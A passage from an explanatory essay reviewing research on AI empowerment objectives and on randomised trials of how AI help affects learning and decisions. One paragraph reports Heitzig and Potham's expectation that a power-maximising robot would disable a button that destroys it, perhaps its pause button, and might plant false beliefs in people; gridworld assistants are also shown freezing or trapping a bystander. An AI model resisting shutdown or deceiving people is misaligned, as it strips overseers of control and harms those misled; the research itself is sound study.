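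For example, a woman is in a room with one door to a garden and another to a library. She is equally likely to head for the garden, head for the library or stay. While both doors are locked, every move leaves her in the room, so H(S) is zero and she has 0 bits of empowerment. If an assistant unlocks both doors, her move determines which of three equally likely end states occurs, so she has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the assistant instead predicted that she wanted the garden and carried her there whatever she did, every move would have the same result. Her empowerment would then be 0 bits, even if the prediction was right and she was delighted.

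An assistant that carried her wherever she asked would give her as much empowerment as the open doors, because three requests would lead to three different places. Like Sally's tea robot, it would choose the route and do all the walking. Her empowerment would fall only if the result stopped depending on her. In this model, a machine can do more by itself without any loss to the person, which is another counterexample to the claim that the tradeoff is necessary.

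Many researchers instead use effective empowerment, the same mutual information computed from how the person actually behaves. It is easier to estimate because a training program can record what people do but can't try out everything they might have done. The two measures can differ a lot. If the woman chooses the garden nine times in ten and splits her other choices evenly, her effective empowerment is about 0.57 bits. If she always chooses the garden, it is 0, although both doors are still open. A person with settled tastes therefore scores lower than one who chooses at random.

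### Helping without guessing the goal

Assistants usually try to infer what a person wants, and a wrong guess can leave her worse off than no help. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed training them to increase the person's empowerment instead. They describe someone trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her past the objects, or it could move them aside so that she can walk. To favour the second kind of help, they add a bonus to the reward from which the robot learns:

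Reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment

The ordinary reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the bonus.

Their first test used a gridworld, a simulated floor of squares, in which heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. With the person shut in at the centre, the empowerment assistant enabled her to reach her goal in all 100 trials. A goal-inferring assistant also succeeded every time when it had only two candidate goals and one was correct, and it was faster, averaging 2.57 steps against 4.8. But its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was the true goal, and to 50% when it treated every square as a candidate. When it failed, it had pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant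 no further clue, and both stayed stuck until time ran out.

Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. An AI copilot could change the player's commands. Computing empowerment was too slow for live play, so the researchers instead simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the final positions varied. Each participant flew 50 episodes with a copilot trained with this measure as a bonus reward and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the first and 17% with the second.

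The better copilot steadied the craft and made participants more successful at the task, though their comments suggest that they lost some control of the side thrusters. They rated their control higher with this copilot, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept the craft stable but prevented it from landing. The substitute measure rewards a wide spread of outcomes, but it doesn't isolate the player's influence, because player and copilot fly the same craft.

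*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for more complicated settings. It trains one model to predict later states from the current state and the actions of both the person and the assistant, and another to predict them without the person's action. If the first model gives what actually happened a much higher probability than the second does, the person's action mattered, and the assistant gets a larger reward. The assistant also learns to value the person's future influence, so it may act now to give them more influence later.

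On the gridworld with two blocks, this method did about as well as Du and colleagues' method. With five or more blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then tested their assistant in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. A program trained by imitation played the human. In a cramped kitchen their assistant scored about 91 points on average, compared with 69 for random moves, 39 for an assistant that inferred the human's reward and 5 for the older method. In another kitchen the assistant followed the human's lead. It waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

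They also proved that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, the person's expected reward is at least a constant times the square root of her effective empowerment. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that her possible aims are spread evenly over all states. Real people want a few things and are indifferent to most others, so the guarantee may not hold for them. The experiments didn't include real people. Later work has adapted the approach to language models in a training method called Empower.

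### When helping one person costs another

An assistant can increase its user's control by reducing somebody else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to coordinate their work. To study such cases, they built five-by-five gridworlds with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander are simulated people who take the shortest path to their goals, get a new goal after reaching each one, and don't learn from what the assistant does.

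The assistant is trained to serve only the user. One version maximises the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead, and the other infers her goal and helps her reach it. Yang and colleagues count the bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant leaves him with less empowerment than he would have if it acted at random.

Their theorem concerns actions that increase the user's present and future empowerment but decrease the bystander's, such as closing a passage the bystander needs when doing so helps the user. If the trained assistant chooses such actions more often than the random one, and the bystander loses more from them than he gains from the rest of its behaviour, he ends up with less empowerment overall. The theorem is close to arithmetic, since it assumes that his losses exceed his gains. But it attributes his loss to the assistant's repeated choices, and not just to the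 existence of a narrow passage.

The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of powers. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
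| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues describe the rows as increasing capability, though they differ in the moves available to the assistant, not in its skill at using them. Harm to the bystander didn't rise steadily with these powers. When the empowerment-maximising assistant could move any box, the rate fell significantly, from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had more ways to help the user and so got in the bystander's way less often. With the goal-inferring assistant, the rate hardly changed at this step but reached 96% when the assistant could freeze the bystander. They suspect that this assistant treated his movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to stop him because its calculation already assumed that he would move at random.

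The bystander lost influence in several ways. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, he began trapped in a corner, and the assistant never freed him because the user had nothing to gain from it. This counts as disempowering him because the comparison is with a random assistant, which would sometimes move the boxes and let him out by accident. He would have been just as trapped with no assistant.

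The percentages also depend on the design of these small worlds and how the study measures empowerment. Every user starts hemmed in by boxes, so the layouts aren't a sample of ordinary shared spaces. The study estimates empowerment by fixing a person's first move and then letting everyone move at random for the remaining steps. The estimates therefore reflect the position the assistant has left the bystander in, but not how the trained assistant would respond to his next move. The study shows that helping one person can reduce another's control without any hostile intent, but it can't show how often this happens in offices or homes.

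An obvious remedy is to train the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased his empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached his goals more often, but the user reached hers less often. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that no weighting is obviously correct. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each could take.

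In this study, what one person loses, another gains, and the assistant gains no autonomy. As with the ambulance handler and the caller, anyone who claims that AI autonomy reduces "human autonomy" has to specify whose autonomy it reduces.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Even with a single user, an assistant that maximises empowerment can provide the wrong kind of help. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove this with a choice between two interfaces for a person who has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The first interface blocks all four goals but gives her seven switches unrelated to them. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second interface disables the switches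 and lets her reach whichever goal she pursues. She can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the first interface, which prevents her from reaching any of her goals.

Scrambled results cause a similar problem. If the assistant took the woman in the room to the library whenever she asked for the garden, and vice versa, she would still have 1.58 bits, because her request would still determine where she ended up.

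Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, offer an alternative that refers to goals directly. For each goal a person might have, their robot estimates the probability V that she would reach it if she tried. Her power is then

Power = log₂ of the sum of V² over all her possible goals

This is roughly the number of goals she could reliably reach, expressed in bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2, or 1 bit, but someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits. The woman with two open doors again has 1.58 bits. If she made a mistake one time in five, whichever of the three places she wanted, her power would be log₂ (3 × 0.8²), or about 0.94 bits. If the assistant swapped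 the garden and the library without her realising, the only goal she could reliably achieve would be staying where she was, and her power would be 0.

Because the calculation allows for mistakes, this robot would shorten a menu long enough to cause them, whereas one that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible. It would also sometimes ask for confirmation. In an example from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and the robot does best to act only after an order and one confirmation. The robot would also commit in advance to how it responds to commands, since people can plan better around a predictable machine.

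Heitzig and Potham also propose a way to combine the power of different people. The robot gives each person a score of −2^(−W), where W is that person's power in bits, and adds up the scores. If two people have 1 bit each, the total is −½ − ½ = −1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, her score alone is −1. The other person's score is always below zero, so no gain to that person can make up for her loss. Unlike a simple sum of empowerment, this protects a person's last real choice.

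With these settings, however, a person's last choice is protected only against gains to one other person. If two others each gained enough power, the total could improve even though she had lost that choice. A parameter, ξ, controls how strongly the robot favours the least powerful, and the 2026 paper proves that the protection holds against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 people who start with 1 bit each. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to a million such people would require ξ to be about 20, compared with 1 in the 2025 experiment.

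That experiment used a small gridworld in which a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. The robot didn't know her goal and learned only to increase her long-term power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. The robot chose these steps itself, and the person could then go where she liked.

The same objective has less welcome consequences. Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot with this objective would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because its help counts towards human power and destroying it would end that help permanently. If it judged its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. This conflicts with Floridi and Cowls's requirement that people be able to take back what they delegate. The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if this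 helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it would occur only when it increased human power as they measure it. But that defence depends on the measure including everything that matters about power, and they expect it to miss some aspects. Partly for this reason, they have the robot favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one.

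### Valued options, authentic values and lasting skills

These models count options without regard to their worth. Klyubin and colleagues noted that an animal able to produce a flash of light in the dark gains empowerment whether or not the flash is useful. Likewise, a choice between two trivial options counts as one bit, the same as a choice between two careers. Heitzig and Potham's measure has the same limitation because it is designed to depend on how reliably a person can reach her goals, not on which goals they are. The result therefore depends on who lists the possible goals and how finely they divide them.

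Some valuable choices also reduce a person's later options. Myers and colleagues mention a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. The researchers don't want assistants to discourage people from having families, but an assistant trained only to keep options open might do so. Designers could give more weight to the options people value, but then they would have to find out what people value, which they adopted these measures partly to avoid.

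None of the formulas has a term for authenticity, so they give the same result for manipulation as for an ordinary change of taste. Suppose the woman starts choosing the garden nine times in ten because the assistant has spent a month making the library sound dull. Her effective empowerment falls from 1.58 to 0.57 bits, exactly as it would if she had come to love gardening. Her empowerment in the original sense doesn't change, since she could still walk into the library. Heitzig and Potham's figure also stays the same, because she would reach the library if she tried.

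The measures also describe what a person can do while the assistant is present. If the assistant opens a heavy door for her every day for ten years, her empowerment stays high even if she becomes too weak to open it herself. A model could represent this loss by including her strength in the state and recalculating her empowerment without the assistant. But the simulated people in the gridworlds have no skills to lose, and the Lunar Lander study compared two copilots without comparing how well people flew alone before and after using one.

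Heitzig and Potham's intuition is that their robot would teach people useful skills, since this would increase people's later power. But a robot that assumes it will always be available has less reason to teach what it can do itself. They therefore suggest making the robot assume a small probability, at any time, that it will start acting at random or even minimising human power. This would give it a reason to prepare people to manage without it, though the idea has not yet been tested with real people.

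## Experiments on what people can do after the AI is removed

The simulated people in the gridworlds had no skills to learn or lose. To find out how AI affects real people's skills, researchers randomly assign some people to work with an AI and others to work without it, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should start out roughly equal in ability and motivation, so a clear difference on the test is probably an effect of the AI. Most of these trials study people who are learning something, so a poor result usually means that they failed to acquire a skill, not that they lost one they already had.

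### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 Python programmers who were new to Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, what pieces of code do, and finding errors.

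The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the control group, which had no AI, averaged about 67%. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, meaning percentage points. The AI group's average was about 25% lower than the control group's. They also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4 percentage points, which doesn't quite match the first figure. The gap is large either way, and chance alone would rarely produce it (p = 0.01).

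The AI group wasn't significantly faster, either. All 26 people with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of those without it ran out of time. But some AI users spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions.

The control group probably learned partly from its mistakes. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. The gap in quiz scores was widest on the questions about finding errors. People need this skill to check code that an AI has written, so those who learn a library with an AI's help may be poorly prepared to supervise the AI. People who retyped the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but their quiz scores were not notably different.

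This was a small trial of one library, Trio, with a quiz immediately afterwards. The researchers told participants to work as fast as they could, paid each of them $150 regardless of results, and gave them no reason to think they would need Trio again. A programmer who had to use the library at work the next day might have read the generated code more carefully. Shen and Tamkin tested only a chat assistant, but they expect coding agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less of the user.

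### Fractions and reading passages

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading questions in the style of the SAT, an American college admissions test.

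The table shows how people did on the final three problems, after the AI group had lost its assistant.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, corrected design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

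Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people had become less persistent. Skipped problems also counted as wrong, so skipping explains part of the gap in solve rates. But even among the problems people attempted in the first experiment, the AI group solved about 71% and the control group about 83%.

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore probably kept many people who were bad at fractions, which would have lowered its average even if the AI had no effect.

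In the second experiment, everyone took a short pretest before the AI appeared, and the researchers excluded those who got all three of its easy problems wrong. This time they excluded similar shares of both groups, about 12% and 13%. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the AI did. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The 6-point gap is the better estimate for fractions. People with perfect pretest scores showed a similar gap, solving 78% of the final problems if they had used the AI and 85% if they had not.

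The reading experiment suggests that the effect isn't limited to arithmetic. Participants read pairs of short texts and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. They did this five times, either with or without AI, and then three times alone. Both differences were significant, although the sample was the smallest of the three experiments and the pretest had only one question.

The control groups in the fraction experiments had a fairly good lesson, because they practised and saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong. One of the three final problems also exactly repeated a practice problem. So the experiments mainly show that people benefit less from practice if an AI does it for them. The evidence about persistence is weaker. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they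 can do, but they didn't test either explanation. Skipping a fraction problem in an online study has no consequences, and someone who skips one out of annoyance at losing a convenient tool might still persist in an exam.

### Taking answers and taking hints

Both research teams also looked at how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns of use.

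| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
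| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. Those participants solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the control group's 77% and 7%.

The researchers randomly assigned only access to the AI, and participants chose how to use it, so these figures can't establish that people avoid the harm by asking for explanations instead of answers. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious, patient or able to begin with, in which case they would have scored higher whatever they did. Poor understanding could also lead people to rely on the AI, rather than result from it. A programmer who understands nothing about Trio has little choice but to keep asking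 the AI to fix his code, so his confusion may explain both his 31 minutes and his poor score. The highest average in the table, 86%, also comes from only two people.

Liu and colleagues' data illustrate this problem. Thirty-seven people in the AI group said they hadn't used the assistant at all, and the chat records show that most of them never sent it a message. They had much the same experience as the control group, but solved 89% of the final problems, compared with the control group's 77%. The assistant can hardly have caused this difference. More probably, people who were good at fractions saw no need for help, which would also mean that the answer-takers included fewer such people. The groups had similar pretest scores, but three easy problems are too few to measure ability well. Answer-takers did worse on the final problems than on the pretest, while the control group's score hardly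 changed, but this comparison also depends on who chose to take answers.

### One model, two tutors

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested whether the kind of help matters by assigning it at random in an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and they then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

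The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave it, for every problem, the correct solution, the mistakes teachers expected, and instructions to offer hints without giving away the answer.

During practice, the control classes earned 28% of the available marks, the GPT Base classes about 42%, and the GPT Tutor classes about 65%. On the exam, the control classes averaged 32%, the GPT Tutor classes did about as well, and the GPT Base classes averaged about 27%. Bastani and colleagues describe the GPT Base result as a 17% reduction, measured relative to the control group's score. The drop was 5.4 percentage points, compared with 17 percentage points in the programming trial.

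The guided tutor, GPT Tutor, prevented the harm and more than doubled students' marks in practice, but it didn't improve what they could do alone. Students judged both tools too favourably. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it. Students who rely on their own impression of what they have learned may therefore see no reason to change how they use the AI.

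The two tools differed in accuracy as well as in how readily they gave answers. When Bastani and colleagues sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. Students might therefore have done badly on the exam because GPT Base taught them wrong methods. The researchers checked this by matching each exam problem to its practice problem. The harm from GPT Base wasn't significantly greater on problems where its reasoning was more often wrong, though there was weak evidence that arithmetic errors mattered. They conclude that students mostly used it as a crutch. Liu and colleagues' experiments support this, since their assistant had the correct solutions and people still did worse afterwards. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but that also makes copying from them more rewarding.

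Each exam came straight after practice, the study took place in one school, and technical problems kept students in five class sessions from using their assigned tools. The trial is still better evidence than patterns of use that people chose themselves. It also separates the effect of design from that of capability, because both tools ran on GPT-4 and only one reduced what students could do unaided.

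### When AI teaching works

Other trials found that people learned more with AI. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with physics classes at Harvard in which students worked through problems with an instructor. Each of the 194 students studied one topic at home with the tutor and another in class, and half of them started with the tutor. Their median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI lesson, so the gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. Students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about 60 minutes of learning in class.

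The tutor was based on GPT-4, like the tools in Turkey, but its designers had planned the whole lesson. They supplied step-by-step solutions, had the software take students through each problem one part at a time, and instructed the model to keep them actively involved. Every student experienced both methods, so differences in physics ability between groups are unlikely to explain the result. But the trial didn't compare the tutor with studying the same material at home without AI. Kestin and colleagues attribute the result partly to students setting their own pace, which a good textbook would also allow. There were also 174 test scores from the class lessons but only 142 from the AI lessons. If weaker students were more likely to be missing from the AI scores, the tutor would look more effective than it was.

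Smaller or less certain studies point the same way. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly gave 274 people mathematics hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only those with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those with none, although the two kinds of hint didn't differ significantly. Because hints were assigned at random, this is better evidence that hints can help than the comparison between hint-takers and answer-takers. It doesn't show that hints are better than answers, since nobody was given answers instead. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a trial with 165 teenagers that also found better results. In that trial, human tutors approved or edited an AI's messages before sending them. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*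 pooled four studies of simulated surgery with 268 participants and found a small advantage for AI tutoring over expert teaching, but the reviewers rate this evidence as low-certainty.

All these systems were built or supervised for teaching. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning either. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. One group could use any AI tool, including a ChatGPT account that was already open on the computer, and the other group could use none. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the control group got 56.3% of the questions right and the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher. About a week later, the control group averaged 49.5% and the AI group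 scored 5.1 points higher. Both groups also wrote essays without AI at that stage, and the AI group's were clearer and more relevant to the question.

Cheating may explain some of the first result. Students in the AI group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on that test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to about a third of the group's advantage. The gains were also very small among students with the lowest grades. But the advantage a week later is hard to dismiss, and it contradicts any general claim that unrestricted AI makes people learn less.

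The tasks may explain much of the difference from the earlier trials. Shen and Tamkin asked people to finish quickly, and Liu and colleagues gave them a fixed series of problems. Contractor and Reyes asked students to learn a topic, told them they would be tested, and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. The AI group spent about the same total time as the other students, but less of it writing and more of it reading and searching for information. Most students in the AI group used ChatGPT to explain concepts, and fewer than a third had it draft text. Contractor and Reyes warn that students with other things to do might use AI to finish sooner, and so learn less overall.

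They also separated students who mainly worked with the AI from those who mainly had it do the work. Students who had the AI do the work wrote much better essays than the control group while they had it, but this advantage was gone a week later. Those who worked with the AI kept more of their gain on the tests. Students again chose these methods for themselves, and neither group's advantage on the later test was statistically significant on its own.

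Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. On average, AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between people. GPT Base lowered exam results by 0.19 standard deviations, while students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment gained 0.27. The average combines carefully designed tutors with ordinary chatbots, so it isn't an estimate of how much a student will gain from using ChatGPT.

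Using AI may also make little difference to how well people perform without it afterwards. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people diagnosed the root cause of a problem, with or without AI, and then answered questions about it alone. Having used AI did not detectably harm their answers, and less educated participants did modestly better if they had used it. But the questions came immediately after the task and were about it, so the researchers say the gains "carry over" rather than calling them learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which people benefited from AI while they had it but showed no detectable gain or loss in skill afterwards.

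### Who decides when the learner gets help

A trial with chess players tested whether learners should control when the AI helps them. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited 216 chess club members for 12 weeks of training at home, as Glessmer (2026) describes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. The players practised against a chess program, and the training software automatically gave all of them tips at important moments. Some players, chosen at random, could also ask for help whenever they liked and could have the software show them the best move.

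Players who received only automatic tips improved by 64%, while those who could also ask for help improved by 30%, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. The difference remained in tests weeks after the training ended. Players who could ask for help seldom did so at first, but by the end they were asking for the best move every three or four moves. Strong players did this too. They knew it was bad for them, and one told the researchers that using the option "won't win me games against humans later on".

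Every player had some AI help, so the trial can't show whether either group did better or worse than it would have without any. Even the players who kept asking for moves improved. The trial does show that adding an option made people learn less, and that the effect outlasted the training.

This counts against the claim that people lose autonomy as machines gain it. The players became more competent when the software alone decided when to help. GPT Tutor withheld answers that GPT Base would have given, and its users did better on the exam than GPT Base's users. In both trials, learners ended up less competent when the AI simply did what they asked. The programmers who scored worst also had an assistant with very little autonomy, because it acted only on request.

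Software that refuses people's requests doesn't necessarily give them more autonomy. The players with automatic tips had less control over their training, and an adult who needs an answer for work may reasonably object to a tutor that insists on hints. But the players who, against their better judgement, asked for moves resemble the man who lets a chatbot settle every small doubt and wishes he could stop. By Frankfurt's standard, they weren't acting autonomously when they asked. A player who chose the restricted software in advance would give up some control during the game to become the kind of player she wanted to be.

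### From minutes to years

A test straight after a short session can't show whether a loss lasts. Liu and colleagues' participants used the AI for part of a session of about 15 minutes. Some may have needed a few more problems to get used to working alone, and others might have caught up with an hour of practice. The programmers could have read Trio's manual the next day. Repeated use might make such effects build up, as Liu and colleagues fear, or people might learn when to put the AI aside. We can't estimate the effect of a year's use by multiplying the result of one session by the number of days, because that assumes the effects build up.

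A few trials waited longer before testing people without the AI. Contractor and Reyes found a gain after a week, and the difference among the chess players lasted for weeks. In Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), undergraduates studied AI and machine learning with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT remembered less, which Liu and colleagues cite as evidence of lasting harm. These results conflict, but the trials also differed in their tasks and in the conditions under which people used the AI, so the delay alone can't explain the disagreement.

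The longest studies aren't randomised. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. It compared changes in students' results after they began using AI with changes over the same period among students who hadn't yet started. Homework scores rose by 18%, and the time spent on each assignment fell by 30%. But scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores on entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

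This is what one would expect if students used AI to finish sooner, as Contractor and Reyes warned. The size of the loss is less certain because, as The Decoder points out in *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*, students themselves reported when they had started using AI, and the method assumes that users and non-users would otherwise have developed alike. That assumption would fail if students turned to AI because they were losing interest in school, since their exam results might have fallen anyway. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) instead uses records from a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that AI could easily solve with those it couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work, and concludes that students spent less time on mathematics and learned less from it. This evidence is also indirect,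 because the researchers didn't control who used AI.

A randomised trial over several school years would be more convincing, but researchers would have to keep the control group away from chatbots throughout. This is difficult even in short sessions. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the control group used AI anyway, and in the second about 25% did, despite more explicit warnings.

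## Experiments on decisions made with AI advice

Many institutions let an AI advise on a decision but leave the final say to a person, such as a doctor or a loan officer. To find out whether that person still contributes anything, researchers need to know how often she is right alone, how often the AI is right alone, and how often she is right after seeing its advice. If she is right no more often with the advice than the AI is alone, her final say doesn't make the decisions more accurate, though there may be other reasons for her to have it.

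### Better than the person, worse than the AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, dated 2020 to 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

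That average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so when the AI was better, the person's final say usually made the outcome worse.

One study in the analysis shows the contrast clearly, because it used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy (73%) for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but they didn't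 test this explanation.

Combinations lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but not when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). A writer can supply the ideas and leave the routine passages to the AI, but in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance.

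Results varied widely between experiments, and the analysis left out tasks that a person or an AI could do only with the other's help. It therefore provides little evidence about cases where AI lets people do something new. Comparing a person and an AI working together with the better of the two working alone also assumes that someone knows which is better, and a hospital that has never tested its AI on its own patients may not know.

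### Experiments with newer models

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, and the researchers checked samples of the agents' work. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 comparisons included the AI's performance by itself, and in these the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways, so the researchers treat this as an idea to test.

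*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional reference tools. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have written poor prompts, clung to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't measure any of this. A later trial, cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, did find a modest improvement when doctors used GPT-4.

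*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long documents and detecting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The researchers then tried rules that used the human answer whenever the model was unsure and the people were more confident. The best of these rules was right on 69.3%.

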